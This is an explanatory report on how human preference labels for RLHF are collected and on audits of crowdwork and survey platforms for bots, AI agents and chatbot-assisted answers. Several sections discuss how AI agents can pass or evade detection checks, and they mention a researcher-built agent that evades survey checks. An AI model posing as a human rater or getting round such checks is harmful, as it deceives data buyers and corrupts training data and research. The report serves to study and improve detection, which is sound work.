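# The quality of human preference labels as AI enters crowdsourced rating

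## Preference labels and where the raters come from

A preference label is a person's recorded choice of the better of two or more outputs from an AI system. Companies that build chatbots collect these labels in large numbers and train their systems to produce the kind of answer people preferred, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the people who choose, known as raters, work under contract for data-labelling firms, some take tasks on crowdwork websites, and some vote without pay on public sites. Most work online, where the buyer can't see them, so someone who pays for a human judgment may receive a program's judgment instead. Contamination is the presence of such judgments in data sold or treated as human.

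### From a click to a trained model

Nobody can write down a formula for a kind explanation or a good poem, but people can still tell which of two attempts is better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, that people find this far easier than writing a good answer themselves.

A label starts with a prompt. In Anthropic's early work, raters wrote their own prompts on any subject they liked, while OpenAI mostly used prompts that customers had entered on its website, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what the makers of six model families have published about this process. The developer's current model writes two answers to the prompt, and the rater reads both and marks a preference, often on a scale. Anthropic's scale had eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no middle step for a tie. Developers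 usually discard the strength of the preference before training and keep only which answer the rater chose.

The pairs then train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would. The link between scores and choices is a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers, and the sigmoid function turns the gap between them into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater prefers A. Only the gap matters, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 102 and 101. During training, the software compares each prediction with the rater's recorded choice and adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. If the rater chose B in this example, the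 two scores would move closer together. The formula does not account for who the rater was or how carefully they chose.

A single ranking can produce many preference pairs. Chalkidis reports that raters for InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers at a time, and that OpenAI split each ranking into all its possible pairs. Nine answers ranked without ties make 36 pairs, so a rater who ranks them at random adds 36 unreliable labels to the data.

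In the last step, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts the chatbot towards high scores while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier version. Because the reward model is scoring answers that no rater saw, errors in the labels can spread beyond the prompts where they arose. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which the developers of Llama 3 and Qwen 2 adopted, needs no separate reward model. It trains the chatbot on the same pairs by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

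### Who the raters are

Open crowdwork platforms admit almost anyone who opens an account. On the best known, Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), buyers post tasks at a fixed price, do most of the checking themselves, and can refuse to pay for bad work. Anthropic recruited workers there for its 2022 dataset of about 160,000 comparisons. According to Chalkidis, the company took mainly US workers who held Amazon's "master" qualification, kept the most prolific, and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. It hoped that looser selection would bring in a wider range of opinion.

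Curated platforms, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, do more of the vetting themselves. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, describes one of the best-documented sets of preference data from such a source. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 Prolific members, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and used a slider to score up to four answers to each opening prompt. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour. The researchers discouraged participants from using a chatbot to write their survey answers, but this request could not verify whether they complied.

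Opt-in panels are pools of people who signed up to answer questions for pay, usually a small sum or points per task. Some panel companies sell access only to their own members. Others buy access from each other, and marketplaces resell access to many panels at once, so a buyer may not know which company recruited a given person. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preprint covering ten platforms, similarly divides the market into direct panels, hybrid networks and marketplace aggregators. (The study appears to be Prolific's own, since the company's chief executive, Bradley, describes one with the same 5,200 participants and ten platforms as his research team's work.) Verasight's *Solving the Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* argues that a company with its own panel can monitor a member's answers over weeks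 and months, while a marketplace that outsources collection cannot. Verasight sells access to such a panel, but its point about what each kind of company can observe is fair.

Survey recruiters have also begun to sell preference labels. Respondent's sales page, *Preference data at training speed*, offers to deliver comparisons directly to a developer's training software, with the first pairs in hours and production batches in days. Respondent describes its raters as "verified" but doesn't explain on the page how it verifies them.

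For the most popular chatbots, Lambert says that professional workforces now generate the data. A developer signs a contract with a labelling firm, the two agree on detailed instructions, and the firm hires and pays the workers. The number of raters varies widely. OpenAI had about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, found through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork, and it screened candidates partly by how far they agreed with its own researchers on sensitive content and on rankings. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports 3,603 raters in five countries, all recruited through a labelling platform; half of them completed 67 comparisons or fewer.

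A smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer can expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones, and hopes to see the data improve its model by the fourth or fifth week. A batch labelled by a capable chatbot might well pass this test of usefulness.

Public voting sites offer raters free access to AI models. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees two answers and votes for one or declares a tie. Chatbot companies also occasionally show their own users pairs of answers. Some products use these votes to train the next model, while others use them only to measure the current one. Arena has no wage records or employment checks for its voters, so it has to judge the votes mostly by their patterns. Lambert notes in the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that Arena's commercial testing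 business reached an annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026.

A company that runs a probability panel draws people at random from a list of the population and invites them, so nobody can join by volunteering. The SSRS Opinion Panel in the United States, which supplied the respondents for *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025), recruits by sampling postal addresses and dialing random telephone numbers, and pays members for each survey they complete. These panels exist for opinion research, and none of the developers in Chalkidis's survey reports having found raters through one.

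### How little developers publish

Outsiders cannot match each well-known current model to its source of raters. Chalkidis found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their early labelling reasonably well in 2022 and 2023 and then largely stopped. For Claude 3, Anthropic said it used "several data work platforms" but did not name them. OpenAI published its full instructions to the InstructGPT raters but later took them down; Lambert recovered a copy and hosts it.

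*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of disclosure, twelve of which concern how a company acquires its data. The average company met 31% of those twelve, while Anthropic met 25% and OpenAI 8%. These scores are a loose guide to disclosure about preference labels, because the twelve also cover web crawling, licensed material and synthetic data. Only three deal with new data from people, covering where it came from, what instructions the workers had, and how the company paid and protected them. OpenAI met one of the twelve indicators, so it met at most one of these three, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none.

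Developers of open models don't disclose much more. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods behind them, though in his lecture he says "very few" have. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the closest. Part of the reason is that labelling firms' standard terms often forbid buyers to release the data. Developers may also have less to report. Chalkidis notes that much of the training data is now synthetic, and that the newest documents don't make clear whether human labels were used at all.

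This limits what anyone can conclude from studies of survey and crowdwork platforms. The studies apply directly to a dataset like PRISM, whose raters came from a platform that researchers have tested, but much less directly to a contracted workforce whose recruitment no outsider has seen.

### Five failures

People who complain about "bots" in online data often have several different problems in mind, and the remedies differ.

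Careless humans click without reading. Buyers look for them with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. A failed check is easy to misread. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* recounts criticism of the researchers Webb and Tangney, who used raw MTurk responses and assumed that anyone who failed a check was a bot.

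Other people answer with care but misstate who or where they are, perhaps to qualify for better-paid work. Their labels are human judgments, but from people outside the group the study meant to sample. A profile can also be wrong without the rater lying. Kirk and colleagues found participants from countries where they had not set out to recruit, attributed some of this to outdated or incorrect profiles on the platform, and kept those participants.

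A scripted bot is an older kind of program that fills in forms by fixed rules or at random. An AI agent is a program driven by a language model that reads the task and completes it on its own. An AI-assisted answer comes from a real person with a genuine account who pastes the two answers being compared into a chatbot and picks the one it recommends. All three count as contamination, but carelessness and false identities do not, however much damage they do. The categories can also combine. For example, someone with twenty false identities has a strong incentive to automate the ratings.

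A language model's work is harder to detect in preference labels than in almost any other kind of work. An investigator can check essays for stock phrases, a sudden change of style, or near-identical passages from several accounts. A preference label is a closed-ended label, a choice from fixed options, so the investigator has no text to examine, only the choice and perhaps its timing.

Comparisons with a known right answer help catch random clicking. If a buyer hides twenty of them among the real tasks, a bot that picks at random has about a 0.6% chance of getting sixteen or more right. But a language model that can tell a good answer from a bad one will get most of them right, as will a careful person or a rater who copies the model's choices, so passing the check no longer shows that a person made the choices. The check also can't be used on questions of taste or values, where the buyer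 has no known right answer. Asking for a written comment gives the buyer some text to examine, though the PRISM raters wrote only 29 words on average about each conversation.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that even honest human raters often hold no settled preference and make one up on the spot, especially on questions of value. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistent ratings are therefore poor evidence of a bot, because they may come from a person who has never thought about the question.

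### Recruiting through a home or a device

Two approaches try to tie raters to something in the physical world. Neither has a standard name, so this report calls them in-home recruitment and device-anchored recruitment. In-home recruitment finds raters by sampling, contacting or visiting a known household. Device-anchored recruitment admits raters through one identified physical device, such as a phone or a television, and ties their answers to it.

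Probability panels that sample postal addresses already recruit in-home, but those that dial random numbers do not, because a phone number need not belong to a household. Many panels mix methods. Verasight combines address sampling with random text messages and online targeting, so membership alone does not show how a person was recruited. In-home recruitment also does not mean that an interviewer is present while the rater works. When Verasight asked 1,000 people in December 2025 how they would like to take their next survey, 53.2% chose a phone or tablet and 1.5% chose an interviewer in their home. The respondents had already joined a survey panel, so the wider public may feel differently.

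Device-anchored recruitment can use attestation, a cryptographic statement by a device's hardware or maker that the device and the app on it are genuine. The buyer's server accepts labels only from devices that supply a valid statement. It can also limit each device to one rater, which makes a thousand false accounts expensive because they need a thousand phones. Attestation does not prevent a rater with a genuine phone and a properly sampled address from using a chatbot on another device.

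## What audits of survey and crowdwork platforms found

To audit an online platform, researchers post a task there, pay whoever completes it and count the bad answers. Nearly all the published audits used surveys rather than preference labels. Few measured the same source in the same way at least twice, which is necessary to show a decline in quality. Most measured one source on one occasion, which can show only that the source was bad, or worse than another. The audits therefore provide little direct evidence of the steady decline they suggest when read in order, from complaints about MTurk in 2018 to surveys overrun by bots in 2025.

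### Mechanical Turk in 2018

The clearest evidence of a decline comes from MTurk, where researchers began to worry about their data in the summer of 2018. *An MTurk Crisis?* (Chmielewski and Kucker, 2020) compared four waves of responses from before, during and after that summer. During the summer, and to some extent afterwards, more participants failed questions meant to catch invalid answers. A widely used personality questionnaire also became less reliable, and some well-established findings failed to replicate. Screening out bad responses reduced these problems. Because all four waves came from the same platform, the comparison is evidence of change over time.

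Many researchers suspected that low-quality responses came from people abroad posing as Americans. In *Shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, Kennedy and colleagues (2020) checked 38 of their own MTurk surveys, which spanned five years and 24,930 respondents. They looked for people who had answered from outside the United States or through a virtual private server, a rented computer that can hide its user's location. *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, described forum threads in which Venezuelan workers explained how they evaded Amazon's controls, such as by having a relative in the US open an account for them. Inflation in Venezuela was then heading towards 1 million percent, so even small payments in dollars were worth the effort. The threads show that the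 method existed but not how many people used it.

Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, and his colleagues found that the worst MTurk accounts, which other researchers had blamed on bots, belonged to people who lied about where they were. The Association for Psychological Science describes the studies, which ran between 2018 and 2023. The team showed the account holders pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant (*brinjal* in India), and 96% of the problematic respondents gave the Indian name. These respondents also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people tend to do and a program clicking at random would not. When the team invited suspected bots to video interviews, they met people, many of whom spoke little English. CloudResearch sells vetted participants, so Litman has a commercial interest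 in the subject, but the interviews are strong evidence. Most of this research predates the spread of capable chatbots, and the same accounts might behave differently now.

Errors in human data can be systematic. Kay (2025) describes an earlier test in which 562 MTurk participants rated how well pairs of opposite statements described them. Someone who agrees with "I sleep soundly" should disagree with "I do not sleep well", so the correlation between the two should have been negative, but it was +0.54. Random clicking would have pulled the correlation towards zero, so the positive correlation suggests that many participants agreed with whatever they saw. Similarly, a rater comparing two answers might always pick the one on the left, which the buyer can detect by swapping their order.

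MTurk samples have also improved. In *Assessing the Efficacy of a Participant-Vetting Procedure to Improve Data-Quality*, Rivera, Wilkowski and colleagues gave identical questionnaires to three MTurk samples, taken before CloudResearch began vetting the platform's workers, shortly afterwards and nearly a year later. The measures became more reliable and valid once the vetting began. Litman and other CloudResearch staff co-wrote the paper. A researcher interviewed for the Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* said that quality can change rapidly on a single platform, and that researchers only sometimes know why.

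Anthropic collected its 2022 comparisons on MTurk, a few years after the crisis began. The audits are a good reason to ask about the quality of those labels, but they can't be used to estimate the labels' error rate, because Anthropic's workers were not a typical MTurk sample.

### The 2.6% claim

Webb and Tangney (2022) describe an MTurk study that Webb ran as a doctoral student. They judged that at best 14 of the 529 participants (2.6%) had given valid data, and they called these 14 "human beings", implying that the rest were not human. Readers repeated the 2.6% figure as an estimate for MTurk as a whole, although Webb and Tangney disclaim that reading.

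Cuskley and Sulik (2024) report that of the 529 people, 193 did not meet the study's eligibility criteria, 136 failed a quiz about the consent form, and 44 abandoned the task. None of these 373 people completed the study, and most would not count as participants by the usual conventions. The remaining 156 are a fairer denominator. Fourteen out of 156 is 9%, which is still very poor, so the choice of denominator explains only part of the result.

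The rest depends on how Webb and Tangney judged the people who stayed. Sixteen failed attention checks, about 10% of those remaining. In laboratory studies, where nobody doubts that the participants are human, Cuskley and Sulik cite failure rates of 14–18% among motivated or supervised people and up to 28% among unmotivated ones. Webb and Tangney removed another 47 people for their completion times, which can mislead, because a worker may open a survey, leave it for an hour and then answer it with care. They removed 77 for odd or repetitive answers to open questions that asked for ten sentences each. Several participants had written that they would get married or buy a car, which Webb and Tangney treated as suspicious and which Cuskley and Sulik think quite likely from people in their early twenties. (The losses in their list add up to 529 rather than 515, so it seems to count some people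 twice.)

Boredom, low pay or poor English could also have produced the answers that Webb and Tangney attributed to bots. Cuskley and Sulik estimate that the study paid about $6 for up to 50 minutes' work. The guides they cite recommend surveys of 5 to 15 minutes and treat 20 as a reasonable maximum. Webb and Tangney did not filter workers by location, so some may have struggled with the English.

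This reply refutes the 2.6% figure but does not show that MTurk data are reliable. Cuskley and Sulik cite tests in which about 40% of unfiltered workers gave unacceptable data. They also warn that a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that buyers accepted, does not guarantee good work. Webb and Tangney had required a rate above 95%, as The Monkey Cage had advised in 2018. Neither side measured a trend, because the dispute concerns one sample.

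Part of the argument applies directly to preference labels, because raters also get bored. The 70-minute PRISM task was more than three times the suggested maximum length for an online survey. Talking to a chatbot is probably less tedious than filling in a questionnaire, but a buyer who finds poor labels late in such a session should suspect fatigue before AI use.

### Open links and closed pools

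The figure people most often quote as proof of a collapse comes from *AI-Powered Fraud and the Erosion of Online Survey Integrity* (Pinzón, Koundinya and colleagues, December 2024), which reports that usable responses fell from 75% to 10% "in recent years" because of fraud. The study tested 31 fraud indicators on two surveys about agriculture in California. Payment had attracted people who, according to Pinzón and colleagues, could imitate genuine written answers and confirm details they had submitted months earlier. The fall was disastrous for the researchers, but it is weak evidence about online surveys in general, because two surveys can differ in topic, payment and publicity as well as date.

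*Digital Deception*, a case study in the journal *Ethics & Human Research*, comes closer to a fair test of change over time because the researchers tried to repeat the same survey. They ran it successfully through social media in 2021. In 2025 they added CAPTCHA puzzles, limits on where respondents could connect from and checks on their behaviour, but so many bots got in that the team could not use the data. This is only one survey, and one determined attacker could have ruined it.

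*Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys*, an April 2026 review by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, collects many cases of survey fraud. In one, researchers received 981 responses within four hours, of which three were authentic. In a survey of American beekeepers, 4% of 2,622 responses were legitimate. Another team abandoned a survey after deciding that 95% of its responses probably came from bots. The oldest case in the review, from 2005, had a fraud rate of 11%.

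These cases come from different surveys with different methods, so the steep rise they seem to show over time may not reflect a real trend. They are also a skewed sample, because researchers whose surveys attract no bots have little reason to write a paper about it. Fraudsters could also overwhelm an open survey without a language model. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT appeared, one health study that recruited through social media found that 94.5% of its responses were fraudulent.

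NORC also cites estimates that fraud rates are 15–30% across the market research industry and as high as 45% on some platforms. These figures include false identities and repeat entries as well as automated answers, so they are weak evidence of how common automated answers alone are. The review opens with the claim that bots make up nearly half of internet traffic, which is even less relevant to surveys because that traffic includes programs that never fill in a form. NORC recommends using probability panels and runs one itself.

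Open links do so badly partly because nothing limits how often a stranger can enter, while the number of willing real participants is small. Suppose that 100 real beekeepers answer a survey they see on social media, and one person then uses a script to submit 2,400 more responses to collect the reward. The data is now 96% fake. That percentage mostly reflects how hard somebody tried to get the reward, not how honest beekeepers are. Cash rewards give people a reason to try, and a public link can spread quickly to groups that share paying surveys.

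In a closed pool, each account gets an invitation and usually one chance to answer, so a fraudster needs many accounts with normal-looking histories. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) write in *Reply to Westwood* that platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch can track a respondent across many surveys, monitor the device, and look for unusual patterns across the whole pool. An AI agent that passes one survey's checks would still have to build up a credible account and go months without standing out. The argument makes sense, but the letter doesn't measure how often agents overcome these obstacles. One author works for Prolific, another used to advise it, and the journal *PNAS* rejected the letter.

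Developers who buy labels through a contracted workforce are in roughly the same position as a closed pool's customers. A public voting site is more like an open link. Its voters are unpaid, which removes one motive for fraud, but others remain, such as wanting to push a favourite model up the rankings.

### Ten platforms in 2026

In the broadest recent audit, the preprint *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, researchers compared closed pools by recruiting 5,200 people in 13 groups from 10 platforms. They preregistered the study, filing their plan before they collected the data. They flagged 11–16% of the responses from MTurk as coming from AI agents, and no more than 1% from any other platform.

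Prolific paid for this study and its staff led it. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the lead author, Andrew Gordon, and one co-author work at Prolific, and a third author used to advise the company. The others are academics who told the outlet that Prolific had not paid them. The detection tool is also Prolific's, and the company has sold it since February 2026. It promises to refund twice the price of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent.

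The researchers looked for agents in two ways, according to Verasight (2026), which supplied one of the samples and now advertises the result. An automated check searched the session's technical data for signs such as scripts, AI-driven browser tools and unusual navigation. A separate set of six tests covered behaviour such as mouse movement, along with a risk score from an outside fraud-detection service. The range for MTurk probably reflects the difference between these two methods, since Retraction Watch describes a single MTurk group of 400 responses.

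Before the main study, the team tested the environment check on 125 surveys completed by AI agents, 25 from each of five agents, and 124 completed by people. The check flagged all of the agents' surveys and none of the people's. With samples this small, it could still miss up to about 2.4% of agents' surveys or wrongly flag up to about 2.4% of people's. A platform where it flags four of 400 responses, or 1%, may therefore have no agents. The test also covered only five agents, and a fraudster could build another to avoid the check.

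Gordon told Retraction Watch that the flagged responses scored low on consistency, comprehension and honesty. Three chatbots that his team gave the same survey did better than the human participants on nearly every measure. He concluded that the MTurk cases were mostly older scripted bots rather than modern language models. That is a reasonable reading of the responses the tool caught, but the same evidence suggests that an AI agent it missed would have looked like an unusually good participant and been counted as human.

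Sean Westwood, a Dartmouth political scientist who built an AI agent that evades survey checks, turned down an invitation to join the study. He pointed out that nobody outside Prolific can test the tool because the company has not released it. Gordon also said that the participants had high approval ratings, so the audit describes established accounts rather than new ones.

Differences among human respondents affected data quality far more than agents did. Companies with their own panels supplied better data than hybrid networks, which did better than marketplaces, on nearly all of seven measures. The gap was several times larger than the effect of agents or of people using chatbots to improve their answers. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Prolific's chief executive, Bradley (2026), reports that a respondent who met a 90% quality threshold cost $8.26 on a direct panel and $74.43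 through a marketplace. Prolific runs a direct panel, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The result is consistent with an earlier comparison of five sources by Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, in which Prolific and CloudResearch did better than MTurk, Qualtrics and a student pool. Neither study followed its sources over time.

### A conflicting audit

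Zhang, Walatka and colleagues report much higher figures in another 2026 preprint, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They first checked that their tests could separate verified people from three AI agents, then ran surveys on seven platforms. Between 6% and 41% of respondents failed the tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. The Association for Psychological Science gives the failure rates as 6% on Prolific, 10% on CloudResearch and 40% on MTurk.

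Much of the conflict between these estimates may come from how failed tests are interpreted. If every agent fails and 2.4% of honest people do too, a 6% failure rate on Prolific implies that about 3.7% of respondents were agents. But the 2.4% baseline comes from supervised participants, and people at home are more distracted. If 5% of honest online respondents fail, the estimate for Prolific drops to about 1%, which matches the ten-platform study. The baseline matters most on platforms with low failure rates, where a small error in it can account for most of the apparent agents.

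This explanation is much harder to support for MTurk, where honest workers would need to fail about 29% of the time to account for the gap between a 40% failure rate and a 16% share of agents. That is possible, given how many unfiltered MTurk workers supply poor data. The two studies may also have admitted different kinds of workers. Both found that MTurk did far worse than the other platforms they both covered, and that ranking is more reliable than either study's percentages.

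### "Mission Possible" and two-stage recruitment

A group of economists built both kinds of baseline into one audit. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *Mission Possible*, compared responses from online platforms with responses from people in a laboratory and from AI agents. The laboratory shows how often real people fail a check when researchers know that they are real. The agents show whether the check catches a machine. A check is useful only if the laboratory participants usually pass it and the agents usually don't. The economists found high-quality data on some platforms and not on others, which is again a difference between sources at one time. (A later version of the working paper has the plainer title *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*.)

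On their companion website, the Survey Data Quality Lab, they define each check and invite other researchers to submit results. The last column below covers how each check would work for a preference label.

| Check | A response passes if | Can it work when the answer is a click? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | The respondent follows an instruction, such as choosing the option furthest to the left | Yes |
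| Video | The respondent correctly types four numbers that a short video shows one after another | Yes, as an extra question |
| Manual typing | The text arrives through keystrokes, with no pasting and no sudden jump of more than 50 characters | No |
| Typing speed | The typical gap between keystrokes is longer than 75 milliseconds | No |
| AI text detector | The Pangram detector puts the likelihood of AI authorship below 0.5 | No |
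| Bot score | Google's reCAPTCHA gives a score of at least 0.5 | Yes |
| Mouse | The respondent moves the mouse and clicks at least once | Yes |
| Location | The internet address is unique and in the right country, and fewer than five responses share the same coordinates | Yes |
| Device | No other response comes from the same browser or device | Yes |

The typing speed limit is lenient for people, since a gap of 75 milliseconds between keystrokes is about 160 words a minute. In the video check, a program that reads the page's code won't find the numbers if they exist only as moving images, and one that takes a single screenshot will capture at most one of them. An agent that can follow video would pass, so the check may not stay effective.

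Celebi and colleagues propose that researchers recruit in two stages, first inviting a broad group to a short baseline study, then admitting to the main study only those who gave high-quality answers. Cuskley and Sulik recommend the same method and say that, in their experience, combining it with a vetting service cuts the share of unusable participants by a factor of ten.

Repeated checks can remove most careless people while raising the share of AI agents, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 1,000 applicants include 600 careful people, 350 careless people and 50 AI agents, and that the baseline checks pass 95% of the careful people, 25% of the careless people and 99% of the agents. The share of careless people falls from 35% to 12% after one round of checks and to about 4% after a second. The agents' share rises from 5% to 7% and then to 8%, because they pass more often than people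 do. The results of Gordon's chatbots suggest that this is a realistic worry. The remedy is to include a check that agents fail, such as the video, for as long as they keep failing it.

Two-stage recruitment suits preference labelling because raters often work for weeks, and a trial batch costs little by comparison. OpenAI did something similar when it screened candidates for InstructGPT. But NORC warns that strict screening can turn away real people who have slow connections, little experience of computers or unusual habits. A developer who wants labels from a wide range of people would then get a narrower range.

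Researchers are beginning to publish repeated measurements. The Survey Data Quality Lab adds studies as researchers submit them, so its collection depends on what they choose to submit. *Data Quality of Online and Laboratory Participant Pools* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, draft of June 2026) compares pools in separate waves, aiming for about 200 responses per pool in each. At that size, a failure rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the method can detect a collapse like MTurk's in 2018 but would probably miss a small rise in the number of agents. The published values are still provisional.

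### What an audit can't see

*Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) used a task much closer to preference labelling than a survey is. Raters on MTurk and Prolific compared versions of a video and scored the difference in quality, and the researchers repeated each test five times with new groups. Average scores on the two platforms correlated closely (0.94 for individual clips and 0.96 for types of distortion), though Prolific's raters marked frozen frames down more heavily. In a related study of 3,180 people on Prolific, the researchers classed 3% as remote-desktop users, who control a computer elsewhere and may be hiding their location. They found a significantly larger share on MTurk.

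That is encouraging for anyone who buys comparisons from a vetted pool, but the same agreement might not hold for comparisons of chatbot answers. Almost everyone notices a frozen picture, while people often disagree about which answer is better. Close agreement between averages also can't rule out contamination, because raters who all consulted the same chatbot would agree closely with each other.

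No published audit covers the contracted workforces that label data for the largest developers. Even on the platforms that researchers have audited, the checks deal with the account, the device and the person's attention. A real person who asks a chatbot on their phone which answer to choose passes all of these checks, because their mouse movements are human, their address is genuine, and they answer the attention questions correctly.

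*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026) describes a bargaining game with participants from Prolific. The researchers thought that their comprehension test had kept out autonomous bots, but they considered it much harder to detect or stop participants who asked a chatbot for advice on a second device. The ten-platform study found signs that people had used language models to improve their answers, particularly to open-ended or difficult questions. Such use is easiest to detect in text, which contains clues that a preference label does not give the buyer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes a laboratory that saw chatbot-made answers in up to 45% of its submissions and noticed them by their wordiness and by remarks such as "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

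## How often paid workers hand their answers to a chatbot

Most researchers have estimated how often workers consult a chatbot by running submitted text through a detector, often alongside a record of what the worker typed and pasted. Others have asked workers whether they use AI. In October 2026, one team compared workers' ChatGPT histories with the tasks they were doing at the time. The estimates range from 1% to 84%, partly because researchers counted different things on different websites.

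### Text detectors and keystroke records

An early and much-quoted estimate comes from an MTurk study, *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023). In June 2023, the researchers paid 44 workers $1 per summary to condense the abstract of a medical paper from about 400 words to about 100. They chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot. Horta Ribeiro and West had also used it in a study published in 2019, which provided 128 summaries that were certain to be human-written. The team generated 320 more with ChatGPT and trained a detector on both sets. The detector classified 99% of test summaries correctly, while GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, identified only six out of ten ChatGPT summaries.

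Their result, 33–46%, is a range because they set the detector at two different thresholds. They counted 21 of the 46 summaries as ChatGPT's when the threshold was a 50% probability, and 15 when it was 98%. Each figure also has its own margin of error, which is wider than that range, at 31–61% for the higher figure and 20–45% for the lower.

The keystroke records served as a check on the detector. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but pasting alone is weak evidence of AI use because many had pasted phrases from the abstract. At the stricter threshold, the detector classed all five typed summaries as human and flagged 10 of the 13 pasted summaries that shared the least text with the abstract. These results are good evidence that ChatGPT wrote some of the summaries, but they give a poor estimate of AI use across MTurk because they come from only 46 texts and a task well suited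 to AI use.

A month later, a larger team that included Andrew Gordon of Prolific set the same task on that platform. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated that 33–35% of the summaries came from a language model. They then split 720 workers into nine groups to test ways of reducing that share. Some workers were asked directly not to use AI, some were asked less explicitly to use their own words, and the rest got neither request. Each group saw the abstract as ordinary text, as an image, or on a page that blocked copying and pasting.

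The table shows four of the nine groups. The last column gives the share of each group that broke strict rules, for example by finishing impossibly fast or by pasting leftover text from ChatGPT's website.

| Group | Detector's estimate | Admitted using AI | Broke strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| Direct request only | 24.0% | 3.0% | 7.1% |
| Pasting blocked only | 24.1% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
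| Direct request and pasting blocked | 15.8% | 9.1% | 0.0% |

For the workers in the top row, the highest measure is two and a half times the lowest. The direct request alone barely changed the detector's estimate, but admissions fell by four-fifths, probably because people who had just read the request had a reason to deny using AI. When pasting was blocked as well, admissions went back up to 9.1%. Each group had only about 80 people, so some of these differences are noise. Blocking pastes also removes much of the evidence that the strict rules rely on, so the zero in the last row doesn't mean nobody used AI. Of the 31 workers who broke the rules across all nine groups, only 11 admitted it.

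Directly asking workers not to use a chatbot, while also making it harder to use one, cut the detector's estimate of chatbot use by nearly half. But the request also led workers to keep about 6% fewer of the abstract's essential keywords. The journal version, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, predicted that workers would soon use chatbots for multiple-choice questions too, if they weren't doing so already.

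Summarising is an extreme case. Xu and Malkin (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026) measured AI use in an ordinary survey, a five-minute questionnaire about drones and privacy that they ran on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. They flagged anyone who copied a passage from the survey and pasted in one from elsewhere, pasted at least once for every open-ended question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 4 of 50 people (8%) on Prolific and 41 of 49 (84%) on MTurk.

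The MTurk figure may be unreliable. About 41% of those respondents had closely related internet addresses, which suggests an organised group, and people who click at random will sometimes "admit" to using AI. Blocking pastes on MTurk did not produce good data. Xu and Malkin still suspected at least 27.5% of the participants, and 29.4% gave junk answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. On Prolific, the number flagged fell from four people to none with a polite request not to use AI, but with groups of 50 that could be chance.

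The people Xu and Malkin flagged did worse than everyone else on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct against 91%), although the three leading chatbots the two researchers tried all got it right. They suggest that these participants used a chatbot for the writing and clicked through the rest without reading. If so, a buyer who finds a chatbot-written comment beside a preference label can't assume that the chatbot also made the choice, because the rater may have guessed.

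### Asking the workers

Asking workers whether they used AI doesn't require any text to examine, so it could in principle work for preference labels. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) found that 34% of their Prolific participants said they used language models to help with open-ended questions. The study had about 800 participants, according to *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school. About a quarter of them used AI sometimes and fewer than 10% used it very often. The most common reason was to get help expressing their thoughts, and many said they turned to AI when the instructions were unclear. The researchers had promised that an honest answer would not affect anyone's eligibility for later studies.

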